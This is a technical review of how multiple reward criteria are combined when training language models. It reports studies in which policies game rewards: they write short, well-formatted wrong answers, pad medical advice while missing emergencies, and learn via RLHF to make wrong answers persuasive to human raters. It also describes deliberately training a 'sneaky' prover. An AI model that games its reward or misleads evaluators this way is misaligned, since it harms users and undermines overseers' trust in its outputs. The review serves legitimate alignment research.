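*Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) selected training data by setting thresholds for every criterion. Three judge models scored each answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, factuality and conciseness, and a fourth could deduct up to 0.15 from each score for flaws in the reasoning. An answer counted as desirable if its lowest score was at least 7, and as undesirable if its highest was at most 4. In both cases, the scores also had to be close together. Only 1,871 of 54,236 answers (3.45 per cent) met either standard.

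The researchers discarded the rest, including any answer that was strong on one criterion and weak on another. A policy trained this way learns only from answers that are good or bad on every criterion, so it gets no examples of how to resolve a conflict such as the one between A and B. The trained policy's average score on a general chat test rose slightly, from 7.41 to 7.50 out of 10, while its mathematics score fell from 6.45 to 5.70. Yao and colleagues suggest that the data contained few mathematics questions to begin with, and that the conciseness judge may have penalised long derivations. If it did, the rule rejected some sound arguments because they were long.

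### What no weighted sum can select

Take three answers scored only on logical correctness and fluency. One scores 4 and 0, one scores 0 and 4, and a balanced one scores 1.8 on both. With a weight of w for logical correctness and 1 − w for fluency, their rewards are

4w, 4(1 − w) and 1.8

If w is at least one half, the first reward is at least 2. If w is less than one half, the second is more than 2. So the balanced answer never comes first, whatever the weights. ArmoRM's flexible weights don't help, because they depend only on the question and so are the same for all three answers.

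The balanced answer scores higher than either extreme answer under the minimum (1.8 to 0), the product (3.24 to 0) and the log-sigmoid (−1.60 to −2.25). Whether this ranking is an improvement depends on how people use the answers. A reader who gets only one answer may prefer the balanced one to a correct but unreadable text or a fluent but wrong one. But a policy that writes each extreme answer half the time averages 2 on both criteria, more than the balanced answer's 1.8. If only the averages matter, a weighted sum correctly ranks the extremes higher.

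### The Blackwell winner

Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, developed a way to state acceptable trade-offs without weighting the criteria. They ask people to compare options on each criterion separately and record how often each option wins. A developer then specifies a target set, which contains every acceptable combination of win rates. In one example, an option must win at least 40 per cent of comparisons on comfort and at least 40 per cent on speed. In another, both win rates must exceed 30 per cent and add up to at least 90 per cent.

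The Blackwell winner is the option, or random mixture of options, whose win rates come closest to the target set against the rival for which they are furthest from it. In symbols, it is the mixture π that minimises

max over rivals of distance(win rates of π against the rival, target set)

Suppose one chatbot beats another in 70 per cent of comparisons on logic but only 30 per cent on fluency. Neither wins at least 40 per cent on both criteria against the other, but a system that picks one of the two at random for each question does so against either. Against the logical chatbot, it wins 40 per cent on logic (the average of 50 per cent when it picks that same chatbot and 30 per cent when it picks the other) and 60 per cent on fluency. Against the fluent chatbot, these figures are reversed.

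Bhatia and colleagues prove that a suitable target set can reproduce any set of weights, but that some Blackwell winners can't be found with any weights. In their test with simulated self-driving cars, fifty people compared five driving styles on aggressiveness, predictability, speed, caution and collision risk, and said which they preferred overall. A cautious style won overall and under all nine sets of weights the researchers tried, one of which came from the participants' own ratings of importance.

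The researchers computed Blackwell winners for two target sets fixed in advance. Each winner was a mixture that switched at random between styles during the drive. Another 41 people compared these mixtures with the original styles. Against the cautious style, the mixture for one target set, mostly an opportunistic style combined with the cautious one, won 66 per cent of votes, and the mixture for the other won 29 per cent.

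If overall preferences for a mixture were the average of preferences for its parts, the successful mixture would have won about 42 per cent of votes against the cautious style. It won 66 per cent, which suggests that people judge a mixture as a whole, though different people took part in the two rounds. The evidence that the mixture is better is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.03 implies, because the hypothesis was that at least one of two mixtures would win. Allowing for two attempts raises the p-value to about 0.06.

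A further problem arises with chatbots, because a reader usually gets one answer, whereas a passenger experiences both driving styles on one journey. In the example with two chatbots, the mixture meets the target on average, but each reader still gets either the more logical answer or the more fluent one. Win rates also don't measure how large a difference is, so a chatbot that is always slightly clearer than its rivals wins 100 per cent on clarity. Someone still has to choose the target set, and this choice matters as much as the choice of weights, since one of the two sets in the study led to a mixture that people liked less than the ordinary winner. Bhatia and colleagues leave open whether choosing the set could be automated.

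### The case for weighted sums

Weighted sums remain attractive despite these limits because they are simple to calculate and anyone can see from the weights how much of one criterion makes up for a loss in another. If logical correctness has a weight of 2 and fluency a weight of 1, two extra points of fluency make up for one lost point of logic. A developer who finds this too generous can change the weights.

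Weighted sums also give credit for partial success. Suppose a policy writes four answers to a hard problem, which score 0, 1, 1 and 2 for logical correctness. A pass mark of 3 rejects all four, and if every rejected answer earns the same reward, an algorithm such as GRPO has no difference to learn from. A weighted sum gives the highest reward to the answer with 2 points, as long as the others aren't much better written.

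Errors in the scores also do less damage to a sum than to a minimum. If an answer deserves 3 on all four criteria, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the mean of the four scores is 3 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The minimum is about 2 on average, because it is the score with the most unfavourable error, and its standard deviation is 0.7.

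With whole-number scores, a weighted sum can give logical correctness strict priority. The other three criteria can contribute at most 12 points in total, so if logic has a weight of 13, one point of logic outweighs the other three combined. But a reward model predicts fractional scores and makes mistakes. With that weight, an error of 0.1 in the predicted logic score changes the reward by 1.3, more than a full point of clarity does.

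## What happens when a model is trained on the combined reward

Training on a combined reward can make a policy worse at the most important criterion even if every score is accurate. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a similar problem in employment, where a worker divides effort among several tasks and is paid according to measured results. The worker puts more effort into each task until the extra pay no longer outweighs the extra effort. If the tasks compete for effort, higher pay for one draws effort away from the others. For instance, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect teaching creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

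Accurate measurement isn't enough if the pay for a result differs from its value. Suppose a writer can earn either one point for fluency or a quarter of a point for logic in an hour. If every point pays the same, the writer will work only on fluency, even if the employer values a point of logic ten times as highly. To change this, the employer would have to pay more than four times as much per point for logic as for fluency.

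The analogy is loose because a policy does not have a limited supply of effort. A criterion is easy for a policy to learn if many of the policy's answers already meet it, because training can only reinforce answers the policy has written.

### How GRPO reinforces the easier success

The main experiments in this section use GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, and training reinforces answers with a positive advantage. PPO, an older algorithm, compares each reward with a second network's prediction instead of the group's mean.

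Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a hard problem, and each answer earns one point if it is correct and one if it is polished. One answer is correct but curt, like B. Four are polished but wrong, like A, and three are neither correct nor polished.

| Answers | Reward for each | Advantage of each | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct, unpolished | 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 4 wrong, polished | 1 | 0.77 | 3.10 |
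| 3 wrong, unpolished | 0 | −1.29 | −3.87 |

Each success earns the same advantage, but the four polished wrong answers together receive four times as much reinforcement, so the policy will write more answers like them in the next round. A correct and polished answer would earn 2 points and a larger advantage than any of these, but the policy has to write one before training can reinforce it.

### Higher reward, lower accuracy

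Yuan and colleagues observed this kind of shift while training Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 10,000 mathematics problems. The model wrote eight answers to each problem. Each answer could earn up to one point for a correct result, one for the required format and one for an acceptable length, and the three scores counted equally.

Between training steps 35 and 40, the average reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The combined reward for format and length must therefore have risen from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. The policy had learned to write short, correctly formatted wrong answers, which earn two of the three points.

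The drop in accuracy makes recovery harder. If all the problems were equally difficult, about 9 per cent of groups would contain no correct answer at the earlier accuracy, and 47 per cent at the later one. In those groups, the accuracy reward is zero for every answer, so only format and length affect the update.

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, adaptive projection, recalculates the weights during training. With the default settings and three criteria, the weight of each criterion is

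weight = 3 × S × V × P / (sum of S × V × P over all three criteria)

where

S = ln(1 + exp(5 × (average of all three scores − this criterion's score)))

V = 1 + this criterion's standard deviation / this criterion's score

P = ln(1 + exp(−5 × this criterion's recent change))

The scores are running averages over recent training steps. S is large for a criterion that lags behind the others, V for one whose scores vary widely, and P for one whose scores are falling or not improving. Suppose accuracy averages 0.09, format and length average 0.94 each, each individual score is 0 or 1, and the averages are steady. The rule then gives accuracy a weight of 2.87 and the other two 0.06 each. A wrong answer with the right format and length would earn only 0.13.

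The table shows average scores on three sets of test problems, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

The policy trained with adaptive weights scored 24 points lower on format and 25 points lower on length than the one trained with fixed weights. Much of this drop came from hard problems, where long solutions often reached the length limit before the policy could finish them in the required format. Fixed weights still gave a higher plain average of all three scores, so adaptive weights are an improvement only if accuracy matters more than format and length.

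The rule doesn't include that judgement, because it gives more weight to whichever criterion is lagging, unstable or stagnant. If the policy reasoned well but wrote badly, the rule would shift weight from logic to fluency. A developer can add a lasting preference for accuracy, but in this experiment that left accuracy about the same (60.2). With fixed weights that counted accuracy twice as much as each other criterion, accuracy was 45.9, still ten points below the untrained model.

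The collapse also depended on the model and the algorithm. Fixed equal weights raised the accuracy of an older model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, from 8.5 to 15.9, and adaptive weights raised it to 18.6 with almost no loss in format or length. With PPO instead of GRPO, fixed weights left Qwen's accuracy at 54.3, close to its starting value.

### Why an easy reward can win from any starting point

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple model of this competition. A policy chooses among three behaviours and can earn a main reward, such as one for correctness, and an extra reward, such as one for brevity. The easy behaviour always earns the extra reward and has a chance η of also earning the main one. The hard behaviour has the same chance η of earning both rewards, and when it doesn't, it has a chance ρ of earning only the main one. The third behaviour earns nothing.

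With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the hard behaviour is far more reliable at the main task, but the easy one has the higher expected sum:

| Behaviour | Chance of main reward | Chance of extra reward | Expected sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Hard | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1.01 |

The difference between the sums is

(1 − η) × (1 − ρ) = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

Averaging the two rewards instead of adding them halves the difference to 0.045. This doesn't affect GRPO, because it divides by the standard deviation.

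Li and colleagues proved that GRPO then moves the policy towards always choosing the easy behaviour, whatever its starting point. In their example, the policy starts by choosing the hard behaviour nine times as often as the easy one. The hard behaviour becomes more frequent at first, but the easy one eventually replaces it. The policy ends up with a 10 per cent success rate on the main task, when it could have reached 91 per cent.

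The theorem holds whenever η and ρ are below 1 and the aggregation rule treats both rewards alike, gives a higher combined reward for one success than for none, and never gives a lower one for two than for one. When scores are 0 or 1, the sum and the log-sigmoid rule meet these conditions. The minimum and the product don't, because they give zero reward for a single success. The proof leaves out random variation between groups and the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so it describes a tendency that individual training runs may not follow.

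The theorem does not cover unequal weights. In this model, the hard behaviour has the higher expected reward if ρ times the weight of the main reward exceeds the weight of the extra reward. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, this happens when ρ is above about 0.11.

But with GRPO, a small weight may give no protection on problems that the policy can't yet solve. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong and four are brief. With a weight of 0.1 for brevity, the rewards are 0.1 and 0, and their mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the brief answers have an advantage of 1 and the others −1. A weight of 1 for brevity gives the same advantages.

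### Paying for the extra only if the answer is right

Li and colleagues' remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), gives credit for the extra criterion only if the answer meets the main one. With the setting they used, the reward is

reward = correct × (1 + extra) / 2

where both scores are 0 or 1. A wrong answer earns 0, a correct one 0.5, and a correct one that also meets the extra criterion earns 1. In their simple model, GRPO with this reward converges on the hard behaviour whenever that behaviour has any chance of success beyond the cases in which it earns both rewards.

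The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems, with an extra reward for answers under 200 tokens. "Solved" in the table is the share of test problems with at least one correct answer in four attempts, a measure called pass@4:

| Training reward | Solved | Average length in tokens | Answers both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.003 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.118 |
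| Correctness and brevity, equal weights | 0.220 | 9 | 0.207 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.200 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.219 | 9 | 0.205 |
| TAG | 0.581 | 175 | 0.332 |

Under three of the rules, the policy learned to guess an answer in about nine tokens, without working. It still solved more problems than before training, but only about a third as many as with correctness alone. The minimum rule probably failed because it gives a long correct answer the same zero reward as a wrong one, so the policy has no reason to work through a problem at length before learning to shorten the solution. With TAG, the policy's solve rate was 0.053 lower than with correctness alone, but its answers were 44 per cent shorter, and it produced more answers that were both correct and short than under any other rule.

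In another test, the researchers rewarded negative final answers, although only about 5 per cent of the problems had one. With equal weights, nearly every answer became negative and the share of problems solved fell to 0.041, below the untrained model's 0.076. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the result depended on the model. The 4-billion-parameter model kept solving problems (0.616), but a smaller model's share fell to 0.040.

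With the final result as the main criterion and polish as the extra one, TAG would score answer A at 0 and answer B at 0.5. Only an answer that was both right and polished would earn 1. Answer C would also pass the gate, which checks only the result. If a reward model checked logical correctness instead, its errors would affect which answers pass.

TAG, like a pass mark, gives the policy no training signal from a group without a correct answer. This slows training on hard problems, but the policy would have learned the wrong lesson from the same group under the weighted sum.

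TAG can also choose the main criterion itself. It trains a copy of the policy briefly on each reward alone and picks the reward that changes the policy least, on the theory that an easy shortcut pulls the policy towards answers it almost never wrote before. This method picked correctness in every setting Li and colleagues tested. But with human ratings it could well pick fluency, because a model that already writes fluently may hardly change when trained on fluency alone. A developer who knows that logic matters most should therefore set it as the main criterion directly.

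### Rescaling each criterion separately

Another proposal, MO-GRPO, calculates a separate advantage for each criterion and adds up the results, so that a criterion with a wide range of scores can't dominate. In the earlier group of eight, the one correct answer has an advantage of 2.65 for correctness and −1 for polish, or 1.65 in total. Each polished wrong answer has −0.38 for correctness and 1 for polish, or 0.62 in total.

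Rescaling therefore helps in this group by giving a rare success more credit than a common one, but the four polished wrong answers together still receive more reinforcement (2.49). If the group contains no correct answer, the correctness scores don't vary and contribute nothing, so the polished answers keep their full advantage of 1.

In Li and colleagues' brevity experiment, the larger model solved 21.7% of the problems with MO-GRPO, compared with 22.0% for GRPO with equal weights. With the reward for negative answers, MO-GRPO solved only 2.1%. Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division by the standard deviation, didn't prevent the collapse either.

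GDPO rescales each criterion separately and then rescales the combined advantage. In Yuan and colleagues' mathematics experiment, GDPO with fixed equal weights reached an accuracy of 52.5, much better than GRPO's 37.5 but below the untrained model's 55.9. With adaptive weights, GDPO's accuracy rose to 57.2, while GRPO reached 60.7. GDPO may well resist the collapse better than MO-GRPO, but neither study tested both methods. Both methods put the criteria on a common scale without giving correctness priority.

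### How good advice pays for a missed emergency

A rubric can combine dozens of criteria, many of them easy to meet. In medicine, correctly deciding whether a patient needs emergency care may earn as many points as reminding them to drink enough water. If the reward is a weighted sum, a policy that gets the decision wrong can make up the points with easier advice.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured the effect by training Qwen3-4B on medical questions, with a judge model checking each criterion. A different judge then scored the answers on coverage and appropriateness. The coverage score used detailed rubrics like those used in training. The appropriateness score used physician-written criteria that weren't used in training, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral.

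Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

The researchers also tested the reward without training a policy, by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it added 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary, risky test changed the reward by 0.3 points, and removing the key advice lowered it by 0.9. These last two changes are no larger than the effect of a harmless paraphrase, about one point. If the effects are additive, an answer that dropped the key advice and named one more item would have gained about six points.

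Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its points if, for example, the answer delays urgent care.

Grouping criteria changes how much reward the policy gains by improving on each one. Suppose a group has three independent criteria, and the policy meets two of them 90 per cent of the time and the third 20 per cent of the time. Its chance of meeting all three and earning the group's points is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2. Meeting one of the easy criteria one percentage point more often raises that chance by 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 percentage points, while the same improvement on the hard criterion raises it by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the reward were instead a sum with equal weights, both improvements would add the same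 amount.

The researchers tested several rewards in this way, with three training runs for each:

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

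Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. Shorter answers recovered almost nothing, and a penalty for moving away from the reference model helped only when it was strong enough to stop the policy from learning. ProRubric still ended 17.3 points below the untrained model. It adds up the points for its groups, so a policy can still make up for failing one group by scoring well on another.

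Training on a weighted sum can help or harm, depending on the subject. In a comparison across four subjects, it lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The researchers suggest that policies trained on writing may integrate new material into the text instead of appending it, but they leave the question open.

### The sum, the rubric or the judge

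In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) observed a similar decline but attributed it to the judges and the rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge, then had three leading models check the results.

With the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, many of the policy's gains weren't real. Of the medical criteria that this judge newly marked as met, the share that all three checkers rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. The checkers also rated overall quality from 1 to 7 without a rubric. In medicine, quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points respectively.

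Even with the strong judge, the medical results depended on whether the checkers used the rubric. They preferred the trained policy's answers for 85.8 per cent of questions when they used it, but preferred the untrained model's answers for 78.4 per cent when they didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics left out too many of the ways an answer can go wrong. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 8.6 per cent to checks for errors or unwanted material. During training, the share of content criteria the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of checks it passed fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The researchers call this evidence correlational, and they ran each configuration only once.

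The grouping experiment is stronger evidence that the sum itself does harm, because the criteria kept their exact wording. But it leaves two thirds of the loss unexplained, and the judge probably accounts for some of that. On about a quarter of the physicians' criteria, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed the untrained model's answers but the stronger judge failed them. After training on the sum, that share rose to nearly half. The training reward also rose by 22.7 points when the researchers added correct, relevant material that no criterion asked for. A judge that applied the rubric strictly would have given little credit for it.

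The grouping experiment doesn't completely isolate the arithmetic either, because the judge gave one verdict per group instead of one per criterion and may have been stricter when it read the criteria together. Grouping could also create new errors, because it turns several criteria into one requirement with several parts. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, 36 per cent of wrongly credited criteria had several parts, and the answer met only some of those parts.

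The evidence for omissions as a cause is weaker. ProRubric's failure clauses cover some of the faults that ordinary rubrics leave out, and they raised appropriateness from 34.5 to 36.8, a difference small enough to be chance. But one clause per group covers only a few of the ways an answer can fail, so omissions could still be an important cause.

Developers would need to make a different change for each of the three explanations. Even with a better judge, an answer can make up for missing an emergency by earning easy points elsewhere, and grouping doesn't penalise a false statement that no criterion covers.

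### Rewarding different criteria at each step

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, kept the weighted sum but left out a random part of the rubric at each training step. The method scores all the answers in a group on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion earns nothing whenever that criterion is left out.

The training judge and a stronger judge both scored answers from models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters during training. For the largest model on medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. Between steps 400 and 600, the stronger judge's score averaged 28.2 per cent with the full rubric and 30.1 per cent when each step left out about half the criteria. On science questions, the averages were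 50.4 and 57.4 per cent.

Dropout mostly slowed the decline after the peak. On medical questions, the best scores were nearly the same with and without it (31.5 and 31.2). A developer who stopped at the peak would therefore gain little from dropout. But finding the peak requires regular checks with the stronger judge, which costs about 20 times as much.

Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words. If three criteria state the same requirement and each is independently dropped half the time, all three are missing in only one step out of eight. Dropping such criteria together removes the requirement in half the steps, and this improved the stronger judge's scores further. Giving more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differed did worse than using the unchanged rubric (27.0 against 28.2 on medical questions).

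Dropout doesn't give any criterion priority, because each keeps the same relative influence when averaged over many steps, apart from GRPO's rescaling. This may explain why dropout failed in a test by Li and colleagues with rewards for correctness, brevity and negative answers. The policy exploited the last two, and its accuracy fell sharply.

### How soon a policy finds an easy point

In these experiments, it is hard to tell when a policy discovers a shortcut. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this visible by adding a known bias to the reward:

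reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus was 1 if a second judge found a particular feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, a fixed format and self-praise. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with the bonus for each feature on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions.

Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. To see what made the difference, the researchers looked at the first 60 steps and calculated how strongly each feature went together with good answers. Their measure, the odds ratio, is 1 if the two are unrelated and lower if good answers have the feature less often. For the health questions, the results were:

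| Feature | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

The order was the same on the other dataset, where hacking began at step 116 for certain words, 301 for format and 478 for self-praise. This is probably because training on the ordinary score also reinforces any feature that good answers share, so the policy produces the feature more often and receives the bonus more often. The researchers suspect that in the two runs without hacking, the feature was too rare for the policy to discover in time.

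Self-praise that started late did no less damage. On a test of health questions, the policy that learned self-praise scored 36.1, below both the untrained model (42.8) and the policy trained without a bonus (47.4).

If this pattern holds for presentation, a policy should learn early to get reward from fluency, because fluent answers are common and people who reason well often write well too. The easiest feature to exploit would then be one that looked like a sign of quality at the start of training.

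### Applying the results to clarity and fluency

Applying these results to human ratings of clarity and fluency is an inference, because the experiments used rewards for brevity, format, running time and rubric items, and programs or judge models did all the scoring during training. Many of the extra rewards were also all-or-nothing and easy to earn in full, whereas clarity is a matter of degree and raters disagree about it.

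In a closer experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen on ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which ArmoRM had learned from ratings. Fixed equal weights caused no collapse. The correctness score rose from 55.3 to 77.2 and the coherence score from 63.4 to 81.0, and adaptive weights added less than a point to either. Yuan and colleagues explain that the three scores are highly correlated, so they mostly improve together.

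This is reassuring only if ArmoRM can distinguish good reasoning from good writing. ArmoRM also scored the test answers, so if it gave high correctness scores to well-written wrong answers during training, it would have done the same in the test.

Current models already write fluently, so they have little room to raise their fluency scores. If every answer in a group has the same fluency score, fluency has no effect on the update. But when the scores differ even slightly, GRPO magnifies the difference, just as it magnified the small weight for brevity. If all the answers in a group are equally wrong, and half of them score 3.9 for fluency and half 3.8, the more fluent half gets an advantage of 1 and the other half −1.

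## How the trained model's answers change

A reward that makes answers look right can also make errors harder to spot. Rewarding only the correct result creates a different problem, because nothing then keeps the explanation readable.

### Wrong answers that persuade more people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people judge a model's answers less accurately after RLHF. One task, QuALITY, was a reading test in which the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, APPS, the model wrote programs to solve programming problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's automatic tests (34 on average).

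For QuALITY, the researchers trained policies on two reward models, one fitted to people's judgments of such arguments and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. This imitated people in a pilot study, who typically checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own.

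The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers to judge the QuALITY answers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge the programs. The readers had three minutes per answer, and the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. For each task, the raters judged the model's answers to 250 questions before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written them.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
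|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgments of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely improved at either task. The false positive rate (last column), measured on questions that both versions got wrong, rose by 24.1 percentage points with the first QuALITY reward and by 18.3 points on APPS.

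On APPS, the raters' approval rate and error rate both rose by about 14 points after RLHF. Approving more correct programs would have lowered the error rate, so if the share of correct programs stayed the same, practically all the extra approval went to wrong ones. The raters hadn't simply become more generous. They weren't careless either, since they spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540). But they were a weak check even before RLHF, when they were wrong on QuALITY more than 40 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

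Before RLHF, arguments for a wrong choice often contradicted themselves. Afterwards they were more consistent, and raters found their invented evidence more convincing. Programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied on running tests instead of following the code. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the APPS tests. The program written before RLHF passed 58.3 per cent of the APPS tests but failed the rater's first one. Raters can therefore miss errors when an argument is persuasive or a program is hard to follow.

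As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness and had people judge their answers to 160 of the questions. These models got more answers right, and the false positive rate rose much less. On QuALITY, their explanations were generally unconvincing and left many raters unsure, because the reward had not encouraged good explanations.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reviewed the code and concluded that much of the result may be due to major bugs that made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They still accept the general argument that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people.

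The control doesn't settle the matter, because on QuALITY it replaced the learned reward models with an answer key and so couldn't have revealed a fault in them. But the dispute is about how the models came to write these answers, and the raters did misjudge them. The study is still useful evidence that people with little time approve persuasive errors, though it is now weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes such errors more common.

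Developers can instruct a judge model to ignore signals that mislead people, such as the assertive tone that impressed Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers. The judge prompt in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) forbids giving points for confident wording, length, headings or polish by themselves. For criteria about reasoning, the judge must consider whether the argument is valid, relevant and sufficient and whether it supports the conclusion; for clarity, whether the answer is efficient and unambiguous. It must also cap the score if a core factual claim proves false. These rules can make a judge penalize an error only if it detects the error.

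### Right answers that are hard to check

When answers are scored against an answer key, persuasive writing can't raise the score, but only the final result counts. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct results. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, even when the result was right.

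Kirchner and colleagues gave human contractors 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. The contractors could do this reliably for solutions the model wrote before training, but became slower and less accurate as the model trained. They had the most trouble with problems the model couldn't solve reliably, where a check is most useful. The researchers describe this as a loss of legibility, which is close to clarity. A reader can follow a legible solution well enough to spot an error.

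### Training a model against a weaker checker

To keep solutions legible, the researchers used a prover-verifier game. The prover is a language model that writes solutions, and the verifier is a much smaller one that scores how likely each solution is to be correct. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The verifier learns from right and wrong solutions to the same problem, with the Bradley-Terry loss. In the first round, these solutions come from the prover before training.
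2. The prover writes several solutions to each problem in one of two roles. In the helpful role it should be right and convincing, and in the sneaky role wrong and convincing.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the solutions that earn a high reward in each role more probable.
4. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, reset both models and begin the next round.

The verifier learns from the sneaky solutions to recognise errors it would otherwise accept. The helpful prover must then write solutions that the stricter verifier can still follow.

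To calculate the reward, the researchers subtract the mean verifier score for the group from each solution's score. A solution that isn't above the mean gets −1. One above the mean gains the difference if it fits the prover's role and loses the same amount if it doesn't. With made-up verifier scores for four solutions to the train problem, the rewards are:

| Solution | Verifier's score | Score minus mean | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
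|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with every step | 3 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| A: wrong but well written | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| B: right but cryptic | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and badly written | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

B is correct, but in the helpful role it earns no more reward than A. The prover can raise its reward only by writing out the steps that B skips. In the sneaky role, A earns the highest reward and then serves as an example of what the verifier should reject in the next round.

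Kirchner and colleagues also tried a rule that gives −2 to every solution that doesn't fit its role and the verifier's score to every one that does. In the helpful role, B would get 0 and A −2 under this rule. It resembles Li and colleagues' TAG, which rewards an extra quality only if the answer is correct. The rule worked less well here. The researchers suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions soon differed in style, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. They had not tuned this version thoroughly and didn't test it on people.

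With the main rule, the helpful prover became more accurate from round to round, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those it wrote before training, and much more often correct. But it remained less accurate than the model trained on correctness alone. This loss is called the legibility tax. A later paper, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026), puts it at about 20 points (60 per cent against 80).

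The game's success also depended on the verifier's size. Training worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable when it had a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model.

The loss of accuracy may be smaller than these figures imply. The researchers note that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the solutions were less accurate but easier to read. They also used the same text as both the model's working and its explanation. And they tested only one set of fairly easy problems with known answers, so both the gain in readability and the loss of accuracy may differ for a legal opinion.

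Human readers benefited from the game even though only a small model checked the solutions during training. But the game also trains a "sneaky" prover to write convincing errors. In a pilot study, contractors found this prover's mistakes harder to spot in later rounds, though the researchers warn that the pilot had design flaws.

### A second model that writes the explanation

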